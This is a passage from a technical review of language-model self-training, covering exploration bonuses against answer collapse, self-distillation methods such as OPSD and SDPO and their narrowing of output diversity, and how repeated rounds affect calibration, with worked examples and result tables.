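Ding tested the cause directly in a small Transformer that compared sums of digits. A version designed to cancel any shift common to all inputs never collapsed, and adding a shared bias brought the collapse back. Measurements of the initial network ranked the runs well by their risk of collapse but underestimated how often they would collapse. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how many questions a large language model can safely train on.

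### Three regimes for exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus rewards a model for keeping its answers varied. Hwang and Hwang show that the effect of the bonus can depend on the starting distribution as well as on the bonus's strength. In their simplest case, a question has n possible answers, the reward for each answer is its current probability, and a bonus of strength c pulls the answers toward equal probability.

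For ten answers, the three regimes are as follows:

- Below c = 1/n = 0.1, the model almost always settles on one leading answer, even if it starts out nearly undecided.
- Above c = n/(4(n − 1)) = 0.28, it always returns to equal probabilities, even if one answer starts far ahead.
- Between these values, the starting distribution decides the result.

When c is 0.2 and nine of the ten answers are equally likely, the leading answer loses its lead if its probability starts below 23.5% and settles at 76.5% if it starts above that. Preventing collapse early in training therefore takes a weaker bonus than reversing it later.

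These boundaries don't apply to every bonus. A common one rewards rare answers by adding −c · ln(share of samples with that answer). Suppose all but one of G samples agree. The odd one out gets c · ln G, while the others each get 1 − c · ln((G − 1)/G). The odd answer scores higher if c is greater than 1/ln(G − 1), which is about 0.51 for a group of eight.

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If the bonus is added to the reward before this division, the same threshold applies to varied and nearly collapsed models. If it is added afterwards, the division strengthens the majority reward but not the bonus. The threshold is then about 1.38 for a model with varied answers and about 1.55 for one close to collapse, and between these values the outcome depends on the model's starting point.

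Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong for half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the samples gave the same answer. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed after 200 steps. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced the collapse rate to at most 2%, but adding it afterwards left the rate at 62% to 77%.

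Preventing collapse left more problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, but made single answers less accurate. With the bonus before the division, pass@32 was 71%, compared with 56% without it, and pass@1 was 37%, compared with 48%. When a separate reward model chose the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 57% with the bonus and 53% without it, both below the 60% that the untrained model reached with the same selection.

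A bonus that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that if each question is trained separately, such a bonus preserves the order of the answers' probabilities. The model may still produce a right answer that starts in second place, but something other than the bonus must move that answer into first.

Keeping answers varied across questions doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In Ding's Transformer, a bonus for balancing the two answers over each batch stopped the model from giving the same answer to everything. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the answers began to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

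### Results across model families

Much of the evidence for these rewards comes from Qwen models. In the best-known result, Zuo and colleagues applied test-time reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wilson and colleagues report that the accuracy of majority votes among 64 samples on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%.

Other models can respond very differently. He and colleagues ran majority-vote training on DAPO with two models from each of two families. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had collapsed by step 40, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200. A Llama model with further fine-tuning improved at first but later collapsed. A Qwen model that had trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model stayed stable, with more than 80% of its rewards matching those from true labels. The models differ in family, size and earlier training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

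He et al. use the number of training steps before a model collapses to estimate how much it would gain from training with true labels. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps, and those that collapsed later generally gained more from true labels. The test requires no true labels and used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training.

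A gain on one model also doesn't prove that the votes supplied useful information. Ding cites 2025 work by Shao and colleagues in which even random rewards improved some base models. If random rewards help a model as much as majority votes do, the gain may come from something else in the training, such as learning to present answers in the expected format. Comparing the two rewards on the same model, and then on other model families, would help separate these explanations.

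The broadest results suggest that the gains aren't limited to one model. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tested majority-vote training on seven models and five benchmarks and found an average improvement of 20.4 percentage points over the same models before this training. That average could still include models that gained little or got worse.

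## Self-distillation

Majority votes and confidence rewards reduce each output to a single score. Distillation passes on more information, because a student model trains to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student, or a model with the same design trained on the same data.

### When distillation changes nothing

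At each position in a text, the student minimizes −Σ p_T(v) ln p_S(v), where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. The gradient of this loss with respect to the student's score for a token is p_S(v) − p_T(v). If the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher and both use temperature 1, the gradient is exactly zero at every token and the weights don't change. When the student trains on sampled outputs instead, the gradient is zero only on average. Matching full distributions removes the sampling noise that causes neutral drift.

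Four changes break this neutrality:

- With hard labels, the student trains only on the teacher's top answer. If the teacher gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an exact fit puts all the probability on the first after one round.
- Lowering only the teacher's temperature sharpens the target, and every further round sharpens it again. Power self-distillation does the same to whole outputs.
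- Limited capacity or regularization keeps the student from fitting the teacher exactly, so each round can lose some detail.
- Extra information in the teacher's prompt changes its probabilities, even if its weights are identical to the student's.

### Why a few rounds can help and many do harm

Self-distillation first attracted attention because it seemed to improve models without new information. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students with the same architecture as their teachers and found that the students did significantly better. Their networks reached error rates of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 15.5% on CIFAR-100, two image classification tests. However, *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that averaging the predictions of successive generations works worse than averaging those of the same kind of networks trained independently.

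Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain the gains for regression, where a model fits a curve to numerical labels. The fit includes a penalty on complicated curves. Any set of labels is a sum of independent patterns, or components, and each fit multiplies a component by

a / (a + c),

where a is large for components that the penalty allows easily, such as smooth trends, and c is the strength of the penalty. Self-distillation uses the fitted values as the next round's labels, so the factors multiply. Weak components, with small a, shrink faster than strong ones.

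Suppose a strong component has a = 1, a weak one has a = 0.1, and c stays at 0.1. Each fit then multiplies the strong component by 0.91 and the weak one by 0.5. Suppose also that the true curve contains only the strong component, at size 1, and that label noise adds a weak component of size 0.5. The fits then change as follows.

| Stage | Strong component (true size 1) | Weak component (true size 0) | Total squared error |
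|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| First fit | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| One round of self-distillation | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Two rounds | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Four rounds | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Nine rounds | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

One round helps because it removes more noise than signal. Little noise remains after that, so further rounds mostly remove signal. A single fit with a stronger penalty can't reduce the components as unevenly as repeated fits do. However large c is, one fit can reduce the weak component at most ten times as much as the strong one, whereas the ten fits in the table reduce it almost 400 times as much.

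In the full theory, c changes from round to round. Each fit must come within a fixed error of its labels, and as the labels shrink, the same error allows more shrinkage. Eventually a curve that is zero everywhere is within the allowed error, and the solution collapses to it. If the allowed error is zero, every fit reproduces its labels and the loop is neutral again.

Mobahi and colleagues tested image classifiers over more than ten rounds. Accuracy on the original training labels fell, while test accuracy rose and then declined. The same pattern appeared with log-loss, which the theory doesn't cover.

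The theory applies only partly to language models. It describes very wide neural networks reasonably well, but it assumes that every round starts afresh with a penalty that pulls toward zero, whereas fine-tuning usually starts from a trained model and stays close to it. Shrinking all of a language model's token scores toward zero would also make its probabilities more equal, which is the opposite of sharpening. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) argues that classifiers do become less confident with each generation, and that they improve because of this softening. In language models, a small constraint on each fit can still add up over many rounds and erode whatever is hardest for the model to represent.

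### A teacher with the solution in its prompt

Methods from 2026 rely on the fourth change, giving the teacher extra information. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, one training step works like this:

1. The student receives a problem and writes one solution of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, which is the same model before training, receives the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. Instead, it processes the student's solution and gives a probability distribution for the next token at each position.
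3. The loss is the average of KL(p_T‖p_S) over all positions, with a cap on how much any one vocabulary entry can contribute.
4. Training updates the student and leaves the teacher's weights fixed.

Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible next tokens, and the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, assigns them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The update raises the student's probability for the second token and lowers the other two, whether or not the student's solution ends in the right answer. STaR's rationalization also put the answer in the prompt, but the model then trained on text it had written with that hint. In OPSD, the student writes all the text without the solution in its prompt, and no filter removes wrong attempts.

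The cap is there because the two distributions differed most on words of style, such as connectives, which otherwise outweighed the mathematics. The forward KL divergence, KL(p_T‖p_S), penalizes the student for leaving out tokens that are plausible under the teacher. The reverse, KL(p_S‖p_T), penalizes it for producing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, which favors concentrating on a few tokens. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, training with forward KL raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 36.7% to 41.1% after 100 steps, while the model trained with reverse KL ended at 35.0%.

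In two related methods, the teacher is a moving average of the student's weights, so it changes slowly. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), gives the teacher one of the student's correct solutions, or feedback such as the error message from a failed program. The method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses expert demonstrations to teach new tasks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a mathematical model of this second method to show that if the demonstration has no influence, the teacher is just an average of earlier students, and the student can learn nothing new from it.

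### What the best student would do

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, calculate where such training leads when the demonstrations are correct solutions. They use the reverse KL divergence, a teacher fixed at the base model and an extra KL penalty of weight β toward that model. The student then minimizes

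E_d[KL(p‖p_0(· | x, d))] + β · KL(p‖p_0),

where d is a randomly drawn demonstration. Collecting the terms that multiply each ln p_0 gives the optimum

p*(y | x) ∝ p_0(y | x) · exp(E_d[i(y; d)] / (1 + β)), with i(y; d) = ln[p_0(y | x, d) / p_0(y | x)].

The quantity i is the pointwise mutual information between an output and the demonstration, which is positive if seeing the demonstration makes the output more likely. Under a correctness reward with a KL penalty, the ideal optimum preserves the relative odds of all correct outputs. Self-distillation instead favours correct outputs that resemble the demonstrations, and even a wrong output can become more likely if it is similar enough.

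Self-distillation can sharpen a distribution. For example, a model might solve a problem by one of two correct methods, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Seeing a demonstration of either method multiplies that method's odds by four. If the demonstrations come from the model's own solutions, 60% of them use the first method and 40% the second. With β = 0, the odds of the first method rise by a factor of 4^(0.6 − 0.4), or 1.32, which raises its probability from 60% to 66%. With a penalty of β = 1, its probability still rises, but only to 63%.

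If the teacher stays fixed, a student that fits it exactly stops changing at this point. If the new student supplies both the next teacher and the next demonstrations, the first method's probability rises to 76%, 86%, 95% and 98% over the next four rounds. With the forward KL divergence, it rises more slowly, to 77% after five rounds. An ideal pass-or-fail filter would keep it at 60%.

With a single fixed reference solution, as in OPSD, the student moves toward the method the reference uses, even if it previously preferred another. If the reference uses the second method, the first method's share falls from 60% to 27%.

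### Tests of diversity

Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs, using demonstrations from the model's own correct answers. Each graph had several valid routes, some short and easy and others long. On ordinary test graphs, the self-distilled model did well with one attempt but gained little from additional attempts. On a harder set, where missing links blocked some of the routes, it solved almost none of the problems. It also used fewer distinct routes than models trained with GRPO.

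They then compared the two methods on multiple-choice science questions. The table shows averages over four subjects.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 69.1% | 75.5% |
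| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 68.7% | 75.3% |

On these questions, the self-distilled models score higher than the GRPO models with one attempt but lower with sixteen. The questions are weaker evidence than the graphs because each has only four options, so a model that wavers between them scores well on pass@16 without knowing more. Entropy would not have shown the difference, because the self-distilled models had higher entropy per token here than the GRPO models.

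In the graph task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues used outside demonstrations with increasing levels of diversity, but the students' diversity stayed low every time. Robert and Qader (2026) recommend more varied demonstrations in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the field. The formula from Nicolicioiu and colleagues doesn't fully explain the result, because in the example with two methods, showing each equally often would leave the odds unchanged. The moving teacher or the training process itself probably adds to the narrowing.

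Some narrowing also occurs without any demonstration. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) reports that students distilled from a separate, stronger teacher improve on pass@1, but their pass@16 stays well below the teacher's.

### Losing the words of doubt

A teacher that already has the answer has little uncertainty to express, so it assigns lower probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student learns to leave them out. These words often mark the points where a model checks its work or tries another approach. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that suppressing them too much can substantially reduce accuracy, even when all the training solutions are correct.

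*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) isolates this effect by fine-tuning models on 800 of their own solutions, generated without expressions of uncertainty. On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 80.0% (24 problems) to 43.3% (13 problems). All five models tested got worse. Robert and Qader cite a study of five reasoning models in which self-distillation with extra information lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms, although the same approach helped models that had not been trained to reason at length.

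### Benefits and replies

OPSD's main attraction is that it needs little generated text. Zhao and colleagues used one output of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight of up to 16,000 for GRPO. With OPSD, Qwen3-1.7B's average score on three mathematics competitions rose from 37.1% to 42.5% after 100 steps, while GRPO peaked at 37.7%. For Qwen3-8B the gain was much smaller, from 61.8% to 63.4%, and GRPO's best checkpoint reached 64.0%. Fewer tokens also don't necessarily make each step faster. Robert and Qader cite a comparison at equal budgets in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2.

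SDPO's best-known result is 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that this test reused the training problems and held back only some of their unit tests. They repeated the experiment with separate training and test problems. After 200 steps, GRPO had improved three models by 2.6 to 4.9 points on new problems, while SDPO had made them worse by 0.5 to 9.9 points. On the training problems, SDPO still gained about 17 to 18 points on the held-back unit tests. It also produced fewer distinct solutions per problem than GRPO, so the model seems to have learned particular programs more than general skill.

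They questioned OPSD differently, by changing what the teacher received. Qwen3 models can answer directly or "think" at length first. Zhao and colleagues had paired a student that answers directly with a teacher in thinking mode, so the two differed in mode as well as in access to the solution. The next table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the three competitions at the best checkpoint.

| Teacher's mode | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Student answers directly | Student thinks first |
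|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Thinking | Correct | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| Thinking | None | 44.6% | 65.3% |
| Thinking | From another problem | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| Direct | Correct | 19.5% | 64.6% |
| Direct | None | 20.4% | 64.5% |
| Direct | From another problem | 19.1% | 64.9% |

The large gains in direct answers come from the teacher's thinking mode, and the correct solution adds nothing to them. Students of a thinking teacher learned to think in their direct answers, which became several times longer. In the row with a direct teacher and no solution, the student imitates a frozen copy of itself, which is close to the neutral case. As the theory predicts, the student's direct answers barely improved. Its thinking answers still gained 1.4 points, almost as much as under any other teacher, so gains of that size are weak evidence that the solution helps. Choosing the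 best checkpoint may account for some of them.

Adhinarta and colleagues also prove that if an ideal teacher multiplied the probability of every correct output by the same factor, distillation and a policy gradient would initially move the weights in the same direction. They measured how well each method's first update aligned with the policy gradient on new problems, on a scale from −1 to 1. For mathematics with Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored 0.12 and OPSD about −0.16. On Olmo-3-7B, neither score differed clearly from zero. The measure covers only a small first step, and OPSD with a thinking teacher raised accuracy despite its negative score.

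Researchers also disagree about whether self-distillation protects older skills. Robert and Qader note that the SDPO paper reports less forgetting than with GRPO, while another study finds more forgetting when a model learns a series of tasks. Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO training on any of four science subjects lowered average accuracy in the other areas they tested by 7 to 17 points, whereas GRPO raised it by about one point.

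### Proposed fixes

Most proposals weaken the demonstration's influence. *iSDFT* (2026) observes that standard self-distillation treats the teacher's distribution as the complete solution at every position. One alternative in Robert and Qader's review starts from a teacher given only the first half of the solution, then adds 60% of the difference between that teacher and one given the full solution. This reduced the student's use of shortcuts by more than 20%. *DemoPSD* (2026) follows the teacher less closely where teacher and student disagree strongly. Robert and Qader report that it outperformed GRPO and SDPO while keeping outputs diverse.

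Other fixes change the information. Using a critique that copies the student's correct steps and rewrites only the wrong ones scored 5.3 points higher than using a reference solution, but it requires a separate critic model. Using a list of criteria for a good answer, without a solution, preserved diversity but improved accuracy only slightly. Robert and Qader found no study that compares all these kinds of information on the same models. Most of the papers they reviewed were preprints less than six months old that tested small models from a single family.

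## What the rounds do to calibration

In the ten-question example, five rounds of self-reward with frozen scores give an exponent of 6 and raise the model's confidence in the first answer from 50% to 95%. That answer is still right on half of the questions. The model has lost no information, though, because raising the new probabilities to the power 1/6 (a temperature of 6) restores the original 50%, 30% and 20%.

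Changing the temperature can't restore a model's lost discrimination, its ability to separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones. Suppose a model answers questions with two options each. On half of them it is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and on the other half it is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Squaring and renormalizing its probabilities raises these confidence levels to 99% and 69%, but the more reliable answers still have higher confidence, and a temperature of 2 reverses the change. If training instead leaves the model 75% confident on every question, it is still calibrated, because 75% of its answers are right. But its confidence no longer shows which answers to trust, and rescaling would still give every answer the same confidence.

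Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. It is 0.45 for the ten-question model at an exponent of 6 and zero for the model that is always 75% confident. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the two-option example, AUROC is 0.70 before and after squaring, and 0.50 once all answers have the same confidence.

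### Five rounds without a filter

Sumit and colleagues measured both properties in their unfiltered loop with Qwen3-1.7B, where output entropy fell by 60% over four rounds. They tested each version on 600 separate multiple-choice questions. They used the probability of the chosen option letter as the model's confidence, after correcting for the model's general preference for some letters. The table shows averages over three runs. Average precision is a second measure of discrimination that gives most weight to the most confident answers.

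| Measure | Before the loop | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of questions | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Accuracy and AUROC changed little, and the change in AUROC is within the margin of error. But the most confident answers became less reliable, falling from 86.7% to 80.0% correct. That is a difference of only eight questions out of 120, but average precision fell by more than chance would explain in each of the three runs.

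The rise in overall confidence was harder to measure because the model was badly overconfident from the start. Its average confidence was already 96.3%, which left little room for an increase, and ECE rose by only 0.015 from an initial 0.391. Anything that lowers such a model's confidence also lowers its ECE, even if the confidence becomes no more informative. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the starting model with a temperature of about 10.5 and applied the same temperature to later versions. After five rounds, average confidence was 4.9 percentage points above accuracy.

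Measuring discrimination also required ranking the answers by exact log-probabilities, because almost half of the starting model's answers had a confidence of at least 99.9999%. Rounding would have tied many of these answers, so any method that made the model less confident would have seemed to improve its discrimination.

### Repeated answers and truncated samples

Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening mainly to training on each answer twice and partly to top-p truncation. The standard loop kept 79.5% of the model's output entropy per round. Turning off truncation alone raised this to 85.6%, and training on each answer only once raised it to 94.4%. On a logarithmic scale, removing the second pass eliminated about three quarters of the decline, and removing truncation eliminated about a third. Truncation removed a larger share of the entropy as the model sharpened. Top-p sampling preserved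 81% of the starting model's entropy but only 64% of the model's entropy after five rounds.

The probability table from the discussion of neutral drift helps explain why a second pass matters so much. If training moves the probabilities a fraction η of the way toward a single sampled answer, expected diversity falls by a fraction η². A second pass over the same answer almost doubles the total movement, so the loss of diversity almost quadruples. At η = 0.1, diversity falls by 1% after one pass and by 3.6% after two. It would fall by only 2% if each pass used a freshly sampled answer, because the two answers may move the probabilities in different directions. A network shares weights between questions, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of the effect.

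Exact sampling with a single pass kept entropy on generated answers flat, but the model still ended 7.3 points underconfident on the multiple-choice test. Sumit and colleagues suggest that two effects compete, with training on tokens the model already predicts confidently making it sharper and giving more weight to tokens it is unsure of making it softer. This would also explain why models became more underconfident when they trained on two or four different answers per question.

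### What the remedies change

Researchers have proposed several remedies for collapse that work by limiting confidence. Sumit and colleagues tested some of them in the same loop, with three runs each:

- Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9.
- An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its next-token distributions spread out.
- Focal loss multiplies each token's log-loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's probability and γ is a positive constant, so confident tokens count for less.
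- Reference mixing replaces half of the model's answers with answers from the dataset.

In the next table, the confidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy after five rounds, measured at the original temperature. A positive gap means overconfidence. The last two columns show ECE at the original temperature and at a new temperature chosen without labels.

| Training in each round | Confidence gap (points) | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident fifth | ECE, old temperature | ECE, new temperature |
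|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +4.9 | 0.704 | 80.0% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Half of the answers, two passes | −0.3 | 0.721 | 81.7% | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| All answers, one pass | −1.7 | 0.727 | 84.4% | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −1.9 | 0.714 | 83.1% | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.0 | 0.715 | 83.1% | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 | 90.8% | 0.147 | 0.094 |
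| Two exact samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 | 88.3% | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 | 88.1% | 0.192 | 0.074 |

No method both made the confidence gap small and clearly improved AUROC. Truncated cross-entropy, the entropy bonus and the single pass nearly closed the gap but did not improve AUROC by more than chance would explain. Focal loss and two samples per question improved AUROC but left the model underconfident.

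The formula for focal loss predicts underconfidence. With only two options and an answer that is right 90% of the time, focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a stated probability of about 69%, while log-loss is lowest at 90%.

Reference mixing shows why the starting point matters. It lowered uncorrected ECE by 0.072, mostly by making an overconfident model less confident. Measured from a calibrated start, the same training made the model 19 points underconfident.

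The control trained on half of the answers complicates the case for a single pass, because it ended with an equally small confidence gap despite losing more entropy. Training less may matter as much as avoiding repetition for multiple-choice confidence. Three runs are also too few to show that focal loss improves discrimination more than training on half of the answers.

### Recalibration between rounds

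Choosing a new temperature usually requires questions with known answers. Sumit and colleagues adapted a method that needs only unlabelled questions. After each round, they chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. For every training method except label smoothing, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from fitting the temperature to true answers. Label smoothing trains a model to give every token some probability, so it may change the shape of the model's distribution as well as the temperature.

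The label-free correction made little difference in the standard loop, where even fitting the temperature to true answers lowered ECE only from 0.090 to 0.089. It helped much more when training had changed the model's confidence a lot. In a single run with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training only on reference answers raised ECE to 0.247 at the old temperature, and the correction lowered it to 0.057.

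Recalibration can also be combined with a method that improves discrimination. After recalibration, focal loss had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop. These values differ slightly from those in the table because, with more than two options, temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. For example, suppose the options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 on one question and 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 on another. Squaring and rescaling them changes the top answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.52 on the first question and from 0.40 to 0.57 on the second, which reverses their order.

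Entropy matching assumes that the model should be as uncertain after a round as it was before. This was nearly true here because accuracy barely moved. If a filter with an answer key raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, restoring the old entropy would make the model underconfident. Sumit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their loop how the remedies would interact with a correctness filter. They also tested the remedies on only one small model, read confidence from option letters, and did not correct their statistical tests for multiple comparisons.

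The timing of recalibration also matters. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions, write feedback on their own answers and revise them over several rounds. Overconfidence grew, and by the fifth round the high-confidence answers were less accurate than in the first. Calibration done only at the start did not last, and for the weaker model it led to a higher ECE than no calibration at all. The paper's abstract recommends calibrating in every round, but in its results, calibrating once after the last round gave the lowest ECE.

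This experiment is only indirect evidence about self-training. Most of the revision happened through prompting, without updating the model's weights or filtering for correct answers. The fine-tuned versions had trained on an existing self-correction dataset, not on their own outputs from each round. The weaker model's accuracy also fell over the rounds under plain prompting, so some of the increase in ECE came from worse answers.

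### Filtering by the model's confidence

Sumit and colleagues tested one confidence filter, which kept the half of each round's answers that the model was most confident about. The model trained on these answers ended 4.6 points overconfident, while one trained on a random half ended 0.3 points underconfident. The model trained with the filter also lost entropy faster, but AUROC was almost the same, at 0.725 and 0.721. The direction of the calibration effect fits the theory of self-reward, but the result comes from a single run.

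Sumit and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 proof by Fu and colleagues that selection by confidence can prevent model collapse. In that proof, the frozen base model scores several candidate answers to each question. Sumit and colleagues had only one answer per question, so their filter mostly removed questions on which the model had low confidence, rather than selecting among answers to the same question. A filter could prevent the loss of quality that Fu and colleagues study and still make a model too confident.

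### Calibration with an answer key

Filtering against an answer key can still make a model overconfident. Suppose the model from the ten-question example trains on many questions of the same kind but can't tell them apart, and the filter keeps every correct sample. The model gives the first answer in 50% of samples, and that answer is right on half of the questions, so correct first answers make up 25% of all samples. Correct second and third answers make up 9% and 4%. After rescaling, the three answers make up 66%, 24% and 11% of the training data. A model that imitates these data is 66% confident in the first answer, but that answer is still right on only half of new questions.

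Further rounds make this worse. The model started out calibrated, so p_0(y) is also the share of questions on which answer y is right, and every round multiplies the probabilities by it:

p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y) · p_0(y), and so p_t(y) ∝ p_0(y)^(t+1).

Five rounds give an exponent of 6 and 95% confidence, the same as five rounds of self-reward with frozen scores and β = 1. Log-loss still works as it should, because the first answer makes up 95% of the last round's training data. The model is now calibrated to data in which the filter overrepresents the questions the model tends to get right.

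Keeping one right answer per question removes this bias. If the model draws enough samples to solve every question at least once, the training data contain the answers in proportions of 50%, 30% and 20% in every round, and the model stays calibrated. A cap of ten solutions per problem, as in ReST-EM, removes part of the bias. The example exaggerates the problem, since a real model can tell most questions apart and would become overconfident only where it can't.

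In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for a single round on one right answer per question. The model's last training stage had been reinforcement learning. For word problems and trivia, the model generated answers until one was right, and they trained it on that answer. For four classification tasks, they trained it on the true labels. They also showed the model its own right and wrong answers and trained it to say whether each was correct. For comparison, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same tasks with GRPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows averages over seven tests.

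| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved both calibration and discrimination. This improvement can't be attributed to the filter, because the training data also included true labels and examples of right and wrong answers, which taught the model directly when to be confident. But the result shows that a model can go through a round of training on filtered outputs without becoming overconfident if the rest of the data contain information about errors.

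Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The fall in AUROC after DPO supports this. After GRPO, AUROC and ECE both improved slightly, so the comparison shows only that reinforcement learning did not correct the existing overconfidence. Xie and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower ECE to higher accuracy.

Two other papers find the same weakness in reinforcement learning with an answer key. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training made Qwen3-8B more accurate but raised a measure of its calibration error on competition problems from 0.312 to 0.362. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO improved accuracy more than fine-tuning did but left the model overconfident, while fine-tuning produced much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. Nearly all of the base model's samples ended in a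 confident decision, so there were few cautious samples for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

The objectives explain much of the difference. If each right answer gets a reward of 1, the average reward is highest when the model always gives its most probable answer. Log-loss on right answers is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right. For the same reason, Nakkiran and colleagues predict calibration only for models trained with log-loss. They don't expect it after reinforcement learning or DPO, although their theory doesn't rule it out. For self-training, the prediction covers only calibration to the filtered data, which may differ from the truth.

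A filter can also remove honest expressions of doubt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better choice. An answer-key filter likewise discards every "I don't know" and keeps every lucky guess, so the next model trains only on examples that give an answer.

### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

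Several papers from 2026 report a related calibration failure in models that have been through post-training, the stages after pre-training that turn a model into an assistant. They show that a deployed model may be far from calibrated before its first round of self-training. They don't study repeated training on a model's own outputs, so they can't show what those rounds add.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models and found that instruction tuning harms calibration and that the chat format makes it worse. Models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same text came from the user. A loop that asks a model to rate its own answers could inherit this bias. Overconfidence fell, without retraining, when the answers were presented as coming from the user.

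Other experiments had models choose at random with given probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

To find where the failure arises, Jang and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. They measured error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the OLMo-2 family, the average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Extra pre-training on code did not increase the error in a Qwen model, so more training alone doesn't explain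 the increase. The rise after supervised fine-tuning shows that imitation with log-loss can also concentrate a model's choices, even when the model didn't write the training text.

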